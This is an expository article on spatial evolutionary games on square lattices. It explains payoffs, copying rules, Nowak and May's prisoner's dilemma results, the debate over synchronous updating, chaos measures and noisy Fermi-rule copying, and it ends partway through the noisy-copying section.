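# Spatial evolutionary games on square lattices: how copying neighbours decides which strategy spreads

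## The grid, the games and the copying rules

Spatial evolutionary games are mathematical models of how behaviour spreads among neighbours. Players occupy the cells of a grid. Each player follows one strategy, plays a simple game against the players next to it and adds up its earnings. From time to time, a player compares its earnings with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Players don't plan ahead, and in the basic models they don't remember earlier rounds. Researchers simulate hundreds or thousands of rounds and record which strategies remain and in what proportions.

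Most of this work is about whether cooperators, who give up some of their own payoff to help others, can survive among players who take the help and give none. In a population without neighbourhoods, simple theory often predicts that cooperators die out. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May reported that cooperators could survive on a grid, and many later studies build on that result. Physicists contribute to this research because players who respond only to their neighbours resemble the atoms in models of magnets. The outcome of a model depends on the game, the neighbourhood and the exact copying rule, so a result means little unless all three are stated.

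### Games and payoffs

Szabó and Fáth define a game in *Evolutionary games on graphs* as a list of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action. Most strategies here are the simplest possible: a cooperator always cooperates and a defector always defects.

Classical game theory works out what perfectly rational players would choose if they knew that all the others were rational too. Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption of rationality. The biologist John Maynard Smith interpreted payoffs as fitness, meaning success in leaving offspring (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009, *Evolutionary game theory*). A strategy then becomes common if its users leave more offspring than the rest, even if they do not reason about it. In applications to human societies, payoffs may stand for money or satisfaction,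 and strategies spread as people imitate each other.

A game with two strategies has four payoffs:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator earns | 1 | S |
| a defector earns | b | 0 |

Setting the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0 loses little generality. Any game in which mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection can be put in this form by adding a constant to all four payoffs and then multiplying them by a positive number. The two remaining parameters are the temptation b, which a defector earns against a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff S, which a cooperator earns against a defector.

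Defecting earns a player more against a cooperator if b is above 1, and more against a defector if S is below 0. Either condition makes cooperation harder, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. The game is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed.

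The snowdrift game, also known as hawk-dove or chicken, has only the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Two people are stuck at opposite ends of a blocked road. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel than stay stuck. The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, has only the risk of cooperating with a defector. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. The harmony game has neither the temptation nor the risk, so cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does.

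### When everyone meets everyone

The usual yardstick for a grid is a well-mixed population, in which every player is equally likely to meet every other. Only the share of each strategy matters there. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then earns U = x + (1 − x)S on average, and a defector earns V = bx. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, gives the change of x over time:

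dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U − V)

This equation is a simple model of natural selection, in which each strategy's growth rate per head equals its payoff minus the population average. That average is xU + (1 − x)V, so a cooperator's payoff minus the average is (1 − x)(U − V). Multiplying this by the cooperators' share x gives the equation.

If players copy one another instead of being born and dying, the shares of the strategies follow the same curve, apart from the unit of time. Suppose that each player looks at a randomly chosen other player at a steady rate and copies it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. In any one look, the chance that a defector is looking at a cooperator is x(1 − x), and the chance of the reverse is the same. If cooperators earn more, only defectors switch, and x grows. If defectors earn more, only cooperators switch, and x shrinks. In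 both cases x changes at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)(U − V). Szabó and Fáth give the derivation for any number of strategies.

Substituting the payoffs gives U − V = S − (S + b − 1)x. This is linear in x, equal to S when there are no cooperators and 1 − b when everyone cooperates. The signs of these two values determine the outcome.

| Game | b | S | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
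| Harmony | below 1 | above 0 | all cooperate |
| Snowdrift | above 1 | above 0 | cooperators settle at a share of S/(S + b − 1) |
| Stag hunt | below 1 | below 0 | all cooperate if they start above S/(S + b − 1); all defect if they start below it |
| Prisoner's dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | all defect |

The line crosses zero at the mixed equilibrium S/(S + b − 1), where both strategies earn the same. Only the snowdrift game and the stag hunt have such an equilibrium. In a snowdrift game with b = 1.2 and S = 0.3, it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the population moves towards 60% cooperators from any mixed start because a strategy that becomes too common earns less than the other. In a stag hunt with b = 0.8 and S = −0.3, the equilibrium is also 0.6, but the population moves away from it. A start at 65% cooperators ends with everyone cooperating, and a start at 55% ends with everyone defecting.

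Many grid studies set S to 0 and b above 1, which puts the game on the border between the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. The difference U − V is then −(b − 1)x, so defectors earn more whenever any cooperators are present, and the cooperators die out.

According to a 2009 review by Roca and colleagues, the replicator equation assumes an infinite population, meetings at random or with everyone, no mutation, and a rate of change proportional to the payoff difference. A grid removes the random meetings, and most copying rules also drop the proportionality. The choice of copying rule generally doesn't affect the end state in a well-mixed population, but it can on a grid. A grid model with a non-proportional rule therefore differs from the replicator equation in two ways, and simply comparing the two models cannot separate the effect of the grid from that of the rule.

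### The grid

The standard grid is a square of L by L cells with one player on each. On a four-neighbour grid, a player plays against those on the cells that share an edge with its own. These four cells are called the von Neumann neighbourhood. The eight-cell Moore neighbourhood adds the cells that share only a corner. Modellers join the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom, forming a torus, so that every player has the same number of neighbours.

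The two grids also differ in their clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. It is 0 on the four-neighbour grid, where cells that touch only at a corner, such as those above and to the right of a player, are not neighbours. On the eight-neighbour grid, a player's neighbours form 28 pairs. Eight of these pairs lie side by side around the ring and four touch diagonally, such as the cell above and the cell to the right, so the coefficient is 12/28, or 3/7. A player on this grid who copies a cooperator therefore tends to share some neighbours with that cooperator.

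A player plays the same strategy against all its neighbours and sums the payoffs. If n of its k neighbours cooperate, it earns

n + (k − n)S as a cooperator, and nb as a defector.

*From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026), a study of patterns on the four-neighbour grid, uses these formulas with k = 4. In a well-mixed population, where everyone meets everyone, cooperators and defectors face the same share of cooperators, so a defector in a prisoner's dilemma always earns more. On a grid each player has its own n, so a cooperator with many cooperating neighbours can earn more than a defector with few. Some models add self-interaction, in which each player also plays one game against itself. This adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's, which moves every threshold in the cooperators' favour.

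A run usually starts by making each cell a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Players then update their strategies either synchronously or one at a time. In synchronous updating, all players play, compare payoffs and switch at the same moment, which suits a species whose generations follow the seasons. In one-at-a-time updating, the computer picks a player at random, works out its payoff and those of its neighbours, lets it revise its strategy, then repeats the process. This suits overlapping generations, or people who change their minds at different moments.

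Researchers count time in Monte Carlo steps. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) defines one step as L² single updates, so each player gets one turn on average. But on a large grid, about 37% of the players get no turn in a given step, while others get two or more.

If copying is the only source of change, a strategy that has died out cannot return, so a grid with one strategy left never changes again and is called an absorbing state. If copying involves chance, every run on a finite grid will in principle reach an absorbing state, but the time this takes rises so steeply with the size of the grid that a mixture of strategies can last far longer than any simulation.

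Researchers run each simulation until the shares of the strategies stop drifting, then average the shares over time and over many runs. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 10,000 players for 10,000 steps, averaged the shares over the last 1,000 steps and repeated this 100 times for each game. They argued that an earlier survey by Christoph Hauert, which ran for 48 rounds on a 51 by 51 grid, stopped too early, because copying rules that involve chance need well over 1,000 rounds.

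The grid settles much faster when cells copy their best neighbour. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, used that rule on a torus of 100 by 100 cells with eight neighbours each, and ran it for only 100 rounds from each of 1,000 random starts for every value of b.

### The copying rules

Best-neighbour copying, also called unconditional imitation, involves no chance. Each player finds the neighbour with the highest payoff and copies its strategy if that payoff is strictly higher than the player's own. Otherwise the player keeps its strategy. With synchronous updating, the current grid therefore determines every later one.

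Proportional copying, or the replicator rule, is the grid version of the process behind the replicator equation. The player picks one neighbour at random. If the neighbour earned no more, nothing happens. If it earned more, the player copies it with

probability = (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/M, where M = k[max(1, b) − min(0, S)].

The divisor M is the largest possible payoff difference between two players with k neighbours each, so it keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

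The Moran rule comes from a model of reproduction by the statistician Patrick Moran. In his process one individual, picked with a chance proportional to its fitness, produces a copy of itself that replaces another individual. Szabó and Fáth point out that this amounts to imitation, even though nobody in it makes a decision: one member of a population of fixed size gives up its strategy for someone else's. On a grid, the player considers itself and all its neighbours together and takes the strategy of any one of them with

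probability = (that player's payoff − m)/(sum of (payoff − m) over the player and its neighbours), where m = k min(0, S).

Subtracting m matters only if S is negative, when some payoffs may fall below zero and could not serve as probabilities.

The Fermi rule takes its formula from the statistical physics of electrons. The player again picks one neighbour at random, and copies it with

probability = 1/(1 + exp((own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K)).

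K is the copying noise. Near K = 0, the player almost always copies a better earner and almost never a worse one. At very large K, the probability of copying is close to one half whatever the payoffs are. The lecture notes *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* list fluctuating payoffs, errors in decision-making and free will among the sources of this noise. Many papers write β for 1/K and call it the intensity of selection.

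Under the Moran and Fermi rules, a player sometimes copies a neighbour who earned less, which never happens under best-neighbour or proportional copying. Doubling all payoffs has no effect under the best-neighbour, proportional and Moran rules. Under the Fermi rule it is equivalent to halving K, so K can be interpreted only relative to the payoff scale. Adding a positive constant to every payoff weakens selection under the Moran rule, because it shrinks the relative differences between players.

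### One update by hand

In an example on a four-neighbour grid with b = 1.2 and S = 0, cooperators fill the upper half and defectors fill the lower half, with a straight horizontal front between them. A defector just below the front has one cooperating neighbour, directly above, and earns 1.2. That cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defectors to the left and right also earn 1.2 each, and the defector below earns 0.

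Under best-neighbour copying, the defector becomes a cooperator, because the highest payoff among its neighbours is a cooperator's 3. Only a neighbouring defector with a payoff above 3 could prevent this, and it would need three cooperating neighbours, which would give it 3.6. This can happen on a ragged front but not on a straight one.

For proportional copying, the divisor M is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, so a player that has picked the cooperator switches with probability (3 − 1.2)/4.8 = 0.375. Under the Fermi rule, the payoff difference of 1.8 gives a switching probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.8/K)), which is practically 1 at K = 0.1, 0.86 at K = 1 and 0.54 at K = 10. Under both rules, the player first has a one in four chance of picking the cooperator, and copying any of the three defectors would change nothing. The Moran rule chooses among the player and all four neighbours in one step, so the player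 copies the cooperator with probability 3/(3 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0) = 0.45.

| Rule | Chance of switching once the player has picked the cooperator | Chance of switching in one update |
|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour copying | no random pick | 1 |
| Proportional copying | 0.375 | 0.09 |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Fermi rule, K = 1 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Fermi rule, K = 10 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Moran rule | no random pick | 0.45 |

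The cooperator above the front also updates. Under best-neighbour and proportional copying it never switches, because the only defector among its neighbours earns less than it does. Under the Fermi rule, if it picks that defector, it copies the defector's strategy with probability 0.14 at K = 1 and 0.46 at K = 10. The defector, if it picks the cooperator, switches with probability 0.54 at K = 10, so cooperation has only a slight advantage even though the cooperator earns 3 and the defector 1.2. Under the Moran rule the cooperator, whose cooperating neighbours earn 3, 3 and 4, becomes a defector with probability 1.2/14.2, or 0.08.

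### Copying compared with best response

Economists often use another kind of rule, called best response. The player ignores its neighbours' payoffs and chooses the strategy that would give it the highest payoff against their current strategies.

A defector on the front has one cooperating neighbour, so it earns 1.2 by defecting and would earn 1 by cooperating. Under best response it keeps defecting. Under best-neighbour copying it switches, because the cooperator next to it earns 3. That cooperator has three cooperating neighbours, however, and a defector that switches alone has only one, so it loses 0.2. But if all players copy their best neighbour at the same moment, every defector along the front switches together. Each then has cooperators above, left and right, and earns 3, up from 1.2.

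Best response can also introduce a strategy that no neighbour uses. On a grid full of defectors with b = 1.2 and S = 0.3, the snowdrift game from before, everyone earns 0. Under any copying rule this is an absorbing state, because players can only copy other defectors. Under best response a player switches to cooperation, because cooperating with four defectors would earn 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Szabó and Fáth add that players using best response must know their neighbours' strategies and all of their own options, whereas a copier needs to know only who did well.

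The contrast also matters away from grids. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied well-mixed populations in which players differ and occasionally change strategy at random. They proved that if every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, the long-run share of cooperators cannot exceed one half under either the Moran or the Fermi rule.

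This remains true even where cooperating would raise each player's own payoff. The example is a game in which players may pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and shared equally. If the factor exceeds the number of players, each contributor gets back more than it put in. Players still go on copying defectors, who earn more than contributors because they receive the same share and pay nothing. Rules by which a player compares its payoff with what it could have earned itself, or with a personal target, exceeded the ceiling. On a grid the theorem's condition can fail because neighbours do not share the same partners. The cooperator on the front earned 3, while the defector beside it earned 1.2.

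## Nowak and May's prisoner's dilemma: everyone copies the best neighbour

Nowak and May's 1992 model has one parameter and no randomness after the starting grid. May sets out the rules in *Necessity and Chance*, the text of a lecture he gave in January 1994. The model uses the eight-neighbour grid with self-interaction. The sucker's payoff S is 0, and nobody earns anything from a defector. All players update at once by best-neighbour copying. May considers self-interaction reasonable if each "player" is really an organised group holding a territory.

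May reports that the findings stay qualitatively the same if mutual defection earns a small positive payoff, which makes the game a strict prisoner's dilemma. If everyone played everyone under this copying rule, all players would defect after one round, because the highest earner would always be a defector. On the grid, cooperators can survive, and counting neighbours is enough to work out when.

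### Counting neighbours

Counting its game with itself, a cooperator earns a whole number from 1 to 9, and a defector earns b times a whole number from 0 to 8. Changing b therefore affects which of two such totals is larger only when b reaches or crosses a ratio of these whole numbers, and thirteen such ratios lie between 1 and 2. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* that the same starting grid goes through the same sequence of states for every b between two neighbouring ratios.

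A lone defector among cooperators earns 8b. Each of its neighbours earns 8, because one of their nine games is against the defector, but each also borders a cooperator further out that has met no defector and earns 9. The neighbours therefore copy the defector only if 8b > 9, that is, if b > 9/8. The defector then grows into a 3 by 3 block in one round.

In that block, the central defector earns nothing. The defectors in the middle of each side have three cooperating neighbours and earn 3b, and those at the corners have five and earn 5b. Every cooperator around the block touches both a corner defector and a cooperator earning 9, so the block grows to 5 by 5 if 5b > 9, that is, if b > 9/5.

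If b is smaller, the defectors don't spread beyond the block. Between 8/5 and 9/5 the block doesn't change. Between 7/5 and 8/5 its corners switch to cooperation, leaving a cross of five defectors, which shrinks to one defector and then grows back to nine. Between 9/8 and 7/5 the pattern alternates between one defector and nine. *Spatial Games*, a chapter of Nowak's (2006) textbook on evolutionary dynamics, describes the same cycles for the model without self-interaction, where the boundaries 7/5, 8/5 and 9/5 are each 1/5 lower.

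On a long straight border between cooperators and defectors, each border cooperator plays three of its nine games against defectors and earns 6. Each border defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. The defector switches if 6 is above 3b, so the cooperators advance as long as b is below 2. The border cooperators keep cooperating as long as b is below 3, because each touches a cooperator behind it that earns 9, which is more than 3b.

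When b is between 9/5 and 2, cooperators and defectors can therefore both spread. At b = 1.9, a defector at the corner of a large square of defectors earns 9.5, more than any cooperator, while one on a straight side earns 5.7, less than the 6 earned by the cooperator opposite. The square so grows at its corners and shrinks along its sides. Small groups of cooperators also grow among defectors. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator earns 4, while the best-placed defector next to the block earns 2b, or 3.8.

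Without self-interaction all the thresholds fall, because every cooperator earns 1 less.

| Event | With self-interaction | Without self-interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector converts its neighbours | 8b > 9, so b > 9/8 | 8b > 8, so b > 1 |
| The corners of a defector block spread | 5b > 9, so b > 9/5 | 5b > 8, so b > 8/5 |
| Cooperators advance along a straight border | 6 > 3b, so b < 2 | 5 > 3b, so b < 5/3 |
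| A 2 by 2 block of cooperators grows | 4 > 2b, so b < 2 | 3 > 2b, so b < 3/2 |
| Window in which both sides advance | 9/5 to 2 | 8/5 to 5/3 |

The window without self-interaction is only a third as wide. Cooperators also have a harder time getting started there, because a 2 by 2 block of them now disappears. A 3 by 3 block still grows, but only along its sides, so in the next round it becomes a 5 by 5 square without its corners, which has 21 cells. Nowak also describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that keeps its size as it moves across a field of defectors. When two walkers collide, the cooperators can spread in all directions.

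### What the grid looks like at different values of b

Nowak's pictures of a 100 by 100 torus, without self-interaction, show how the pattern changes with b. At b = 1.10 nearly everyone cooperates, apart from thin lines of defectors and a few single defectors that repeatedly grow to nine and shrink back to one. At 1.35 the lines form a network that pulsates between one and three cells wide. At 1.55 the network is irregular and static. At 1.65, inside the window, most cells are defectors, and clusters of cooperators constantly grow, collide and break up. At 1.70 the grid is nearly static again, with a few clusters of cooperators among defectors.

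The same counting explains the pulsating lines. A defector in a line one cell wide has six cooperating neighbours, three on each side, and earns 6b. The cooperators beside the line earn 5, so the defectors don't switch. Those cooperators also touch cooperators that earn 8, so they copy the defectors only if 6b > 8, or b > 4/3. At b = 1.35 the line therefore grows to three cells wide. The defectors in its outer rows now earn only 3b, less than the 5 earned by the cooperators next to them, so they switch back to cooperation and the line is one cell wide again.

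Inside the window, almost every start leads to the same final share of cooperators, whereas outside it the final share depends strongly on the start. May gives the example of a 400 by 400 grid that began with 60% cooperators. Over 300 rounds, their share settled into fluctuating around 0.318, while their positions kept changing.

### Where 0.318 comes from

The number comes from a simpler case, a single defector in an unlimited field of cooperators, with b between 9/5 and 2. The rules treat all directions alike, so the pattern stays symmetric as it changes from round to round. After t rounds it is 2t + 1 cells wide. It is a square whenever t is a power of 2. After each square, the corners advance and the sides retreat until the next square forms.

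Suppose that i rounds have passed since the last square, which formed at round t. The pattern now measures 2t + 1 + 2i cells across. May estimates that it contains about 4 × 2i × (2t + 1 − 2i) cooperators. One can picture these as filling a notch in each of the four sides, 2i cells deep and 2t + 1 − 2i cells long. Let s = i/t be the fraction of the way to the next square. For large t, dividing the number of cooperators by the area of the pattern gives

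share of cooperators ≈ 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)²

This is 0 at s = 0 and s = 1, when the pattern is a square, and it reaches 0.5 at s = 1/3. Averaged over s from 0 to 1, it gives

4 ∫ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 12 ln 2 − 8 ≈ 0.318

May calls this a crude approximation, but it fits the symmetric patterns better than he and Nowak expected. It also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts, even though those patterns have no notches or symmetry. May wrote that he and Nowak did not know why. For the game without self-interaction, Nowak gives a share of about 0.30 for both kinds of start.

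### Chaos on the grid

In a system without chance, chaos means that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible. Nowak and May saw chaos in the shifting patterns but didn't measure it. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, ran the model with self-interaction on two copies of a random grid that differed in one cell, and counted the cells in which the copies later disagreed. They divided this count by the number expected for two unrelated grids. If the share of cooperators is p, two unrelated grids disagree in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of their cells, which is 43% at p = 0.318.

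For b between 1.8 and 2, the ratio rose to nearly 1, so changing a single cell eventually made the two grids as different as two unrelated ones. For all other values of b, it stayed at or near zero. A player's next strategy depends on its neighbours' payoffs, which depend on their own neighbours, so a change can spread at most two cells per round and needs at least L/2 rounds to cross a grid of side L. The measured time scale was about 0.56 L rounds, close to this limit.

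Both copies kept the same overall share of cooperators. The chaos is in the positions of the cooperators, and their number remains predictable.

Researchers disagree about whether the irregular patterns are also fractal, meaning that similar shapes recur at every scale. One test counts the boxes needed to cover the boundary between cooperators and defectors as the boxes shrink. By this test, an ordinary line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. Alfaro and Sanjuán found a dimension of 2, and Kolotev and colleagues found that it approached 2 as the grid grew. Kolotev's group concluded that the boundary is a random fractal that fills the plane, but Alfaro and Sanjuán concluded that there is no fractal, because the clusters on a 999 by 999 grid all have about the same size.

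Their reading seems simpler. If clusters have a typical size that doesn't depend on the grid, a grid with four times the area has four times as many clusters and four times as much boundary, and this alone gives a dimension of 2. Kolotev and colleagues found that the boundary grew in proportion to the area at every b they tried, from 1.19 to 1.81, including values well outside the chaotic window.

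### Does everyone have to update at once?

Simultaneous updating became the most disputed part of the model. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that players in natural social systems rarely all act at once and often act on old information. They repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a 99 by 99 grid with one defector in the centre, but updated the players one at a time, counting one Monte Carlo step as a generation.

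Simultaneous updating produced the same symmetric pattern that Nowak and May had found. When players updated one at a time, every player was a defector within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any start that contained at least one defector.

A straight border shows part of the reason. Suppose b is 1.9 and one defector on the border switches to cooperation before the others. The defectors on either side of it then have four cooperating neighbours instead of three, and each earns 4b, or 7.6. The highest-earning cooperators next to them or the newcomer earn 7, so these defectors no longer switch, and the newcomer returns to defection at its next update. When the whole row switches together, no defector gets a fourth cooperating neighbour, and the border stays straight. The calculation holds for every b above 7/4, which includes the whole window. Corner defectors still earn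 5b, more than any cooperator, so defectors keep their gains at the corners while cooperators lose theirs along the sides. More generally, Nowak says that chance disturbs the straight lines and that irregular boundaries favour defectors.

Huberman and Glance also tried one-at-a-time updating in which players compared out-of-date payoffs. Some cooperation then survived, and longer delays preserved more of it. This is probably because several defectors along a border can switch before the first switch changes the scores that players compare, which keeps the border straighter.

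Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. May's lecture summarises their case. First, he rejects the idea that continuous time is always the right choice in biology. Second, the three had loosened the assumptions of the model in three ways:

- They scattered the players irregularly over the plane and let each play those within a certain distance.
- They let a neighbour with a lower score sometimes win the cell.
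- They let players update one at a time.

Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of b. Randomness inevitably destroyed the symmetric kaleidoscope patterns, but May regards them as having no direct biological significance.

The two sides partly addressed different questions. Huberman and Glance showed that cooperation collapses at one value of b inside the chaotic window, and the reply showed that cooperators survive over a range of values. In an example from Nowak's book, with one-at-a-time updating, b = 1.59 and no self-interaction, a 3 by 3 block of cooperators expands into a field of defectors. This value of b is just below the window. A defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7.95, slightly less than the 8 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators, so the corner defectors have lost their advantage.

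Roca and colleagues later compared synchronous and asynchronous updating across all four types of two-strategy game. The results were nearly identical under proportional copying. They were also similar for most games under best-neighbour copying, with the main differences where b was above 5/3 and S below about 0.3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region and conclude that the reversal is confined to a small subset of games under one copying rule. However, their players did not play themselves, so their model differs slightly from the disputed one. The 1993 objection still applies to the chaotic window, because the constant mixture with 0.318 cooperators requires everyone to update at once.

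Cooperators can survive even when S is negative rather than 0, so that meeting a defector lowers their payoff. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, uses a strict prisoner's dilemma on a four-neighbour grid without self-interaction. On this reference's scale, one of its games has b = 1.2 and S = −0.2. In that game, cooperators and defectors started in equal shares on a 40 by 40 grid. The cooperators first shrank to a few islands, which then expanded until cooperators were in the majority and the pattern was almost still. With other payoffs, cooperators either died out or survived only as a minority, in small clusters that kept moving or stood still.

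### Why cooperation falls in steps

The share of cooperators falls in steps as b rises, and two of the steps are large. Kolotev and colleagues found that, with self-interaction, the share drops from between 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.3 at b = 9/5, the lower end of the window, where defector blocks begin to grow at their corners. At the upper end, b = 2, cooperators stop advancing along straight borders, and Alfaro and Sanjuán found that defectors take over almost the whole grid.

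Kolotev's group thinks such a drop only weakly resembles a phase transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. Near an ordinary critical point, physicists study how a system changes as the temperature approaches the critical value. Here the grid behaves identically for every b between 7/4 and 9/5 and then switches to a different regime, so there is no gradual change to study.

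In 2026, Segovia-Martin recorded which shapes of cooperator cluster survive. Players in his model do not play against themselves, so the window for b runs from 8/5 to 5/3. The share of cooperators after 100 rounds was about 0.95 at b = 1, 0.43 at 1.60, 0.21 at 1.65 and 0.0002 at 1.67, just above 5/3.

The toughest shape is a filled rectangle at least three cells wide, which he calls a brick. In a 3 by 3 brick, the central cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of a side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The highest-earning defector outside has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. If b is below 5/3, the side cooperators earn more than this defector, and the brick grows. Between 5/3 and 8/3, the defectors outside no longer switch to cooperating, but every cooperator in the brick touches the centre, which earns more than 3b, so the brick stays the same. Above 8/3, it disappears.

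Bricks can therefore still grow at b = 1.65, where cooperation has already fallen to half its level at 1.60. Segovia-Martin attributes the fall to the irregular clusters, which did most of the spreading at lower values of b but stop growing or break up from about 1.60. The bricks are too rare to fill the grid in the time available. At b = 1.66 an average grid contained about 65 clusters of cooperators, nearly all of them still changing. Above 5/3 every surviving cluster was a brick. A share of 0.0002 on a grid of 10,000 cells is an average of about two cooperators per run, or one nine-cell brick in every four or five runs. He concludes that the fall is kinetic rather than critical, meaning that it depends on how often viable clusters form and how fast they grow. The brick doesn't become unstable at 5/3.

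The census explains well what remains above 5/3, but it is less convincing for the range just below, for two reasons. First, defector blocks begin to grow at the corners at b = 8/5 = 1.60, the same point where the irregular cooperator clusters start to fail. Second, the runs may have been too short. Nowak gives a long-run share of about 0.30 in this window, and the 0.21 that Segovia-Martin measured after 100 rounds may not have settled yet.

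Segovia-Martin also ran the game on random networks where everyone has eight neighbours. Cooperation fell at a much lower b than on the grid, to 0.19 at b = 1.45. Random networks contain almost no compact blocks, and the clusters that survived at high b were mostly stars, each a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. The central player earns 8, which keeps the others cooperating. On both the grid and the random networks, cooperation at high b depended on a player whose neighbours all cooperate.

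### Chaos across all two-by-two games

Nowak and May varied only b. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, also from 2026, varies both b and S and maps where best-neighbour copying is chaotic, with simultaneous updating and no self-interaction. It uses the four-neighbour grid for both playing and copying. (Its author describes Nowak and May's players as earning from four neighbours and copying from eight, which does not match May's account of his own model.)

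The study measures chaos in two ways. Both start from two copies of a random grid that differ in a few cells. The first measure, the Derrida slope, is the average number of differing cells after one round for each cell that differed at the start. If it is above 1, small differences grow at first. The second is the proportion of cells that still differ after a long time. Together they separate four kinds of behaviour:

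| | Differences vanish in the long run | Differences persist |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences shrink at first | ordered | subcritical chaos |
| Small differences grow at first | transient chaos | sustained chaos |

Transient chaos occurs, for example, in the harmony game when only 20% of players cooperate at the start. Small differences spread for a while, but eventually everyone cooperates and the two copies become identical. In the subcritical regions, a difference of a few cells dies out, while a larger one can last indefinitely. The author compares this with water in a pipe, whose smooth flow survives small disturbances but can become turbulent after a strong one. Simulations on grids of up to 200 by 200 cells, with runs of up to 100,000 rounds, showed no sign that these regions were an artefact of small grids or short runs.

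The boundaries between the regions are nearly straight lines, and the study derives eight candidates for them by setting the payoffs of a cooperator and a competing defector equal in a particular local arrangement. Which lines matter for the first measure depends on the share of cooperators at the start. The region in which differences persist has the same three boundaries whether cooperators start at 20%, 50% or 80%:

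- b = 4/3, where a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns as much as a cooperator with four (3b = 4). Chaos persists only above this value.
- S = 2b − 3, where a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns as much as a defector with two (3 + S = 2b). For b between 4/3 and 8/5, chaos persists only if S is above this line.
- S = (b − 1)/3, where a cooperator in an isolated pair earns as much as the defector beside it (1 + 3S = b). This takes over as the lower limit for S when b is above 8/5.

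At S = 0, the first two lines limit b to between 4/3 and 3/2, which is exactly the window that Nowak reports for the four-neighbour grid. Chaos doesn't require S to be 0, and most of the chaotic region lies in the snowdrift game. The part in the strict prisoner's dilemma is a small triangle in which S can be nearly as low as −1/3 when b is just above 4/3.

These results assume that all players update simultaneously and copy deterministically. The author leaves one-at-a-time updating and random copying to later work, and expects randomness to replace the sharp boundaries with gradual transitions.

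## The prisoner's dilemma with noisy copying

In Nowak and May's model, players copy without error and all update at once. A second family of models uses the Fermi rule and updates players one at a time. The game is still the prisoner's dilemma, with b above 1 and S at 0 or slightly below it. The copying noise K becomes a second parameter, and the central result is a map of the values of b and K at which cooperators survive.

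### Without a grid, noise only changes the speed

In a well-mixed population with a share ρ of cooperators, let each player play z games with random partners. A cooperator earns U_C = zρ and a defector earns U_D = zbρ. As under proportional copying, defectors pick cooperators as often as the reverse, so the share of cooperators changes at a rate of ρ(1 − ρ) times the difference between the two copying probabilities:

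1/(1 + exp((U_D − U_C)/K)) − 1/(1 + exp((U_C − U_D)/K)) = −tanh((U_D − U_C)/2K)

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument. The equation of motion, which Szabó and Fáth also derive, is

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh((U_D − U_C)/2K)

When b is above 1, defectors earn more than cooperators as long as any cooperators are left, so ρ falls to 0 at every K, but more slowly when K is larger. If b = 1.05, each player plays four games and half the players cooperate, the payoff gap is 0.1, and ρ falls by 0.116 per step at K = 0.1 but by only 0.0125 at K = 1. The gap shrinks as cooperators become rare, which slows the decline further. After a large number of steps t, ρ is about 2K/(z(b − 1)t), which in this example is 1/t at K = 0.1 and 10/t at K = 1.

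If players instead choose their best response, with errors that follow the same formula, those errors can bring cooperation back after it has died out, which copying cannot do. The same game at K = 0.1 then settles with about a third of the players cooperating.

Cooperators need neighbours in more than one direction, so putting the players in a row doesn't help them either. A cooperator next to a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour and earns at most 1, while the defector earns at least b.

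### Two thresholds on the grid

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, simulated the noisy game on grids of 200 to 1,000 cells a side. Each player played against its four neighbours and itself. Unlike most of Nowak and May's patterns, the state the grid settled into did not depend on the starting share of cooperators. Cooperators took over the whole grid when b was below a lower threshold, died out when it was above an upper one, and coexisted with defectors in between.

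At K = 0.5 the thresholds were 1.2687 and 1.6644. At K = 0.1 cooperators survived at higher values of b, up to 1.8472, and made up 51.5% of the grid at b = 1.4. Their share still fell in rounded steps near b = 4/3 and b = 3/2, where the order of whole-number payoff totals changes, and the steps became sharper as K decreased.

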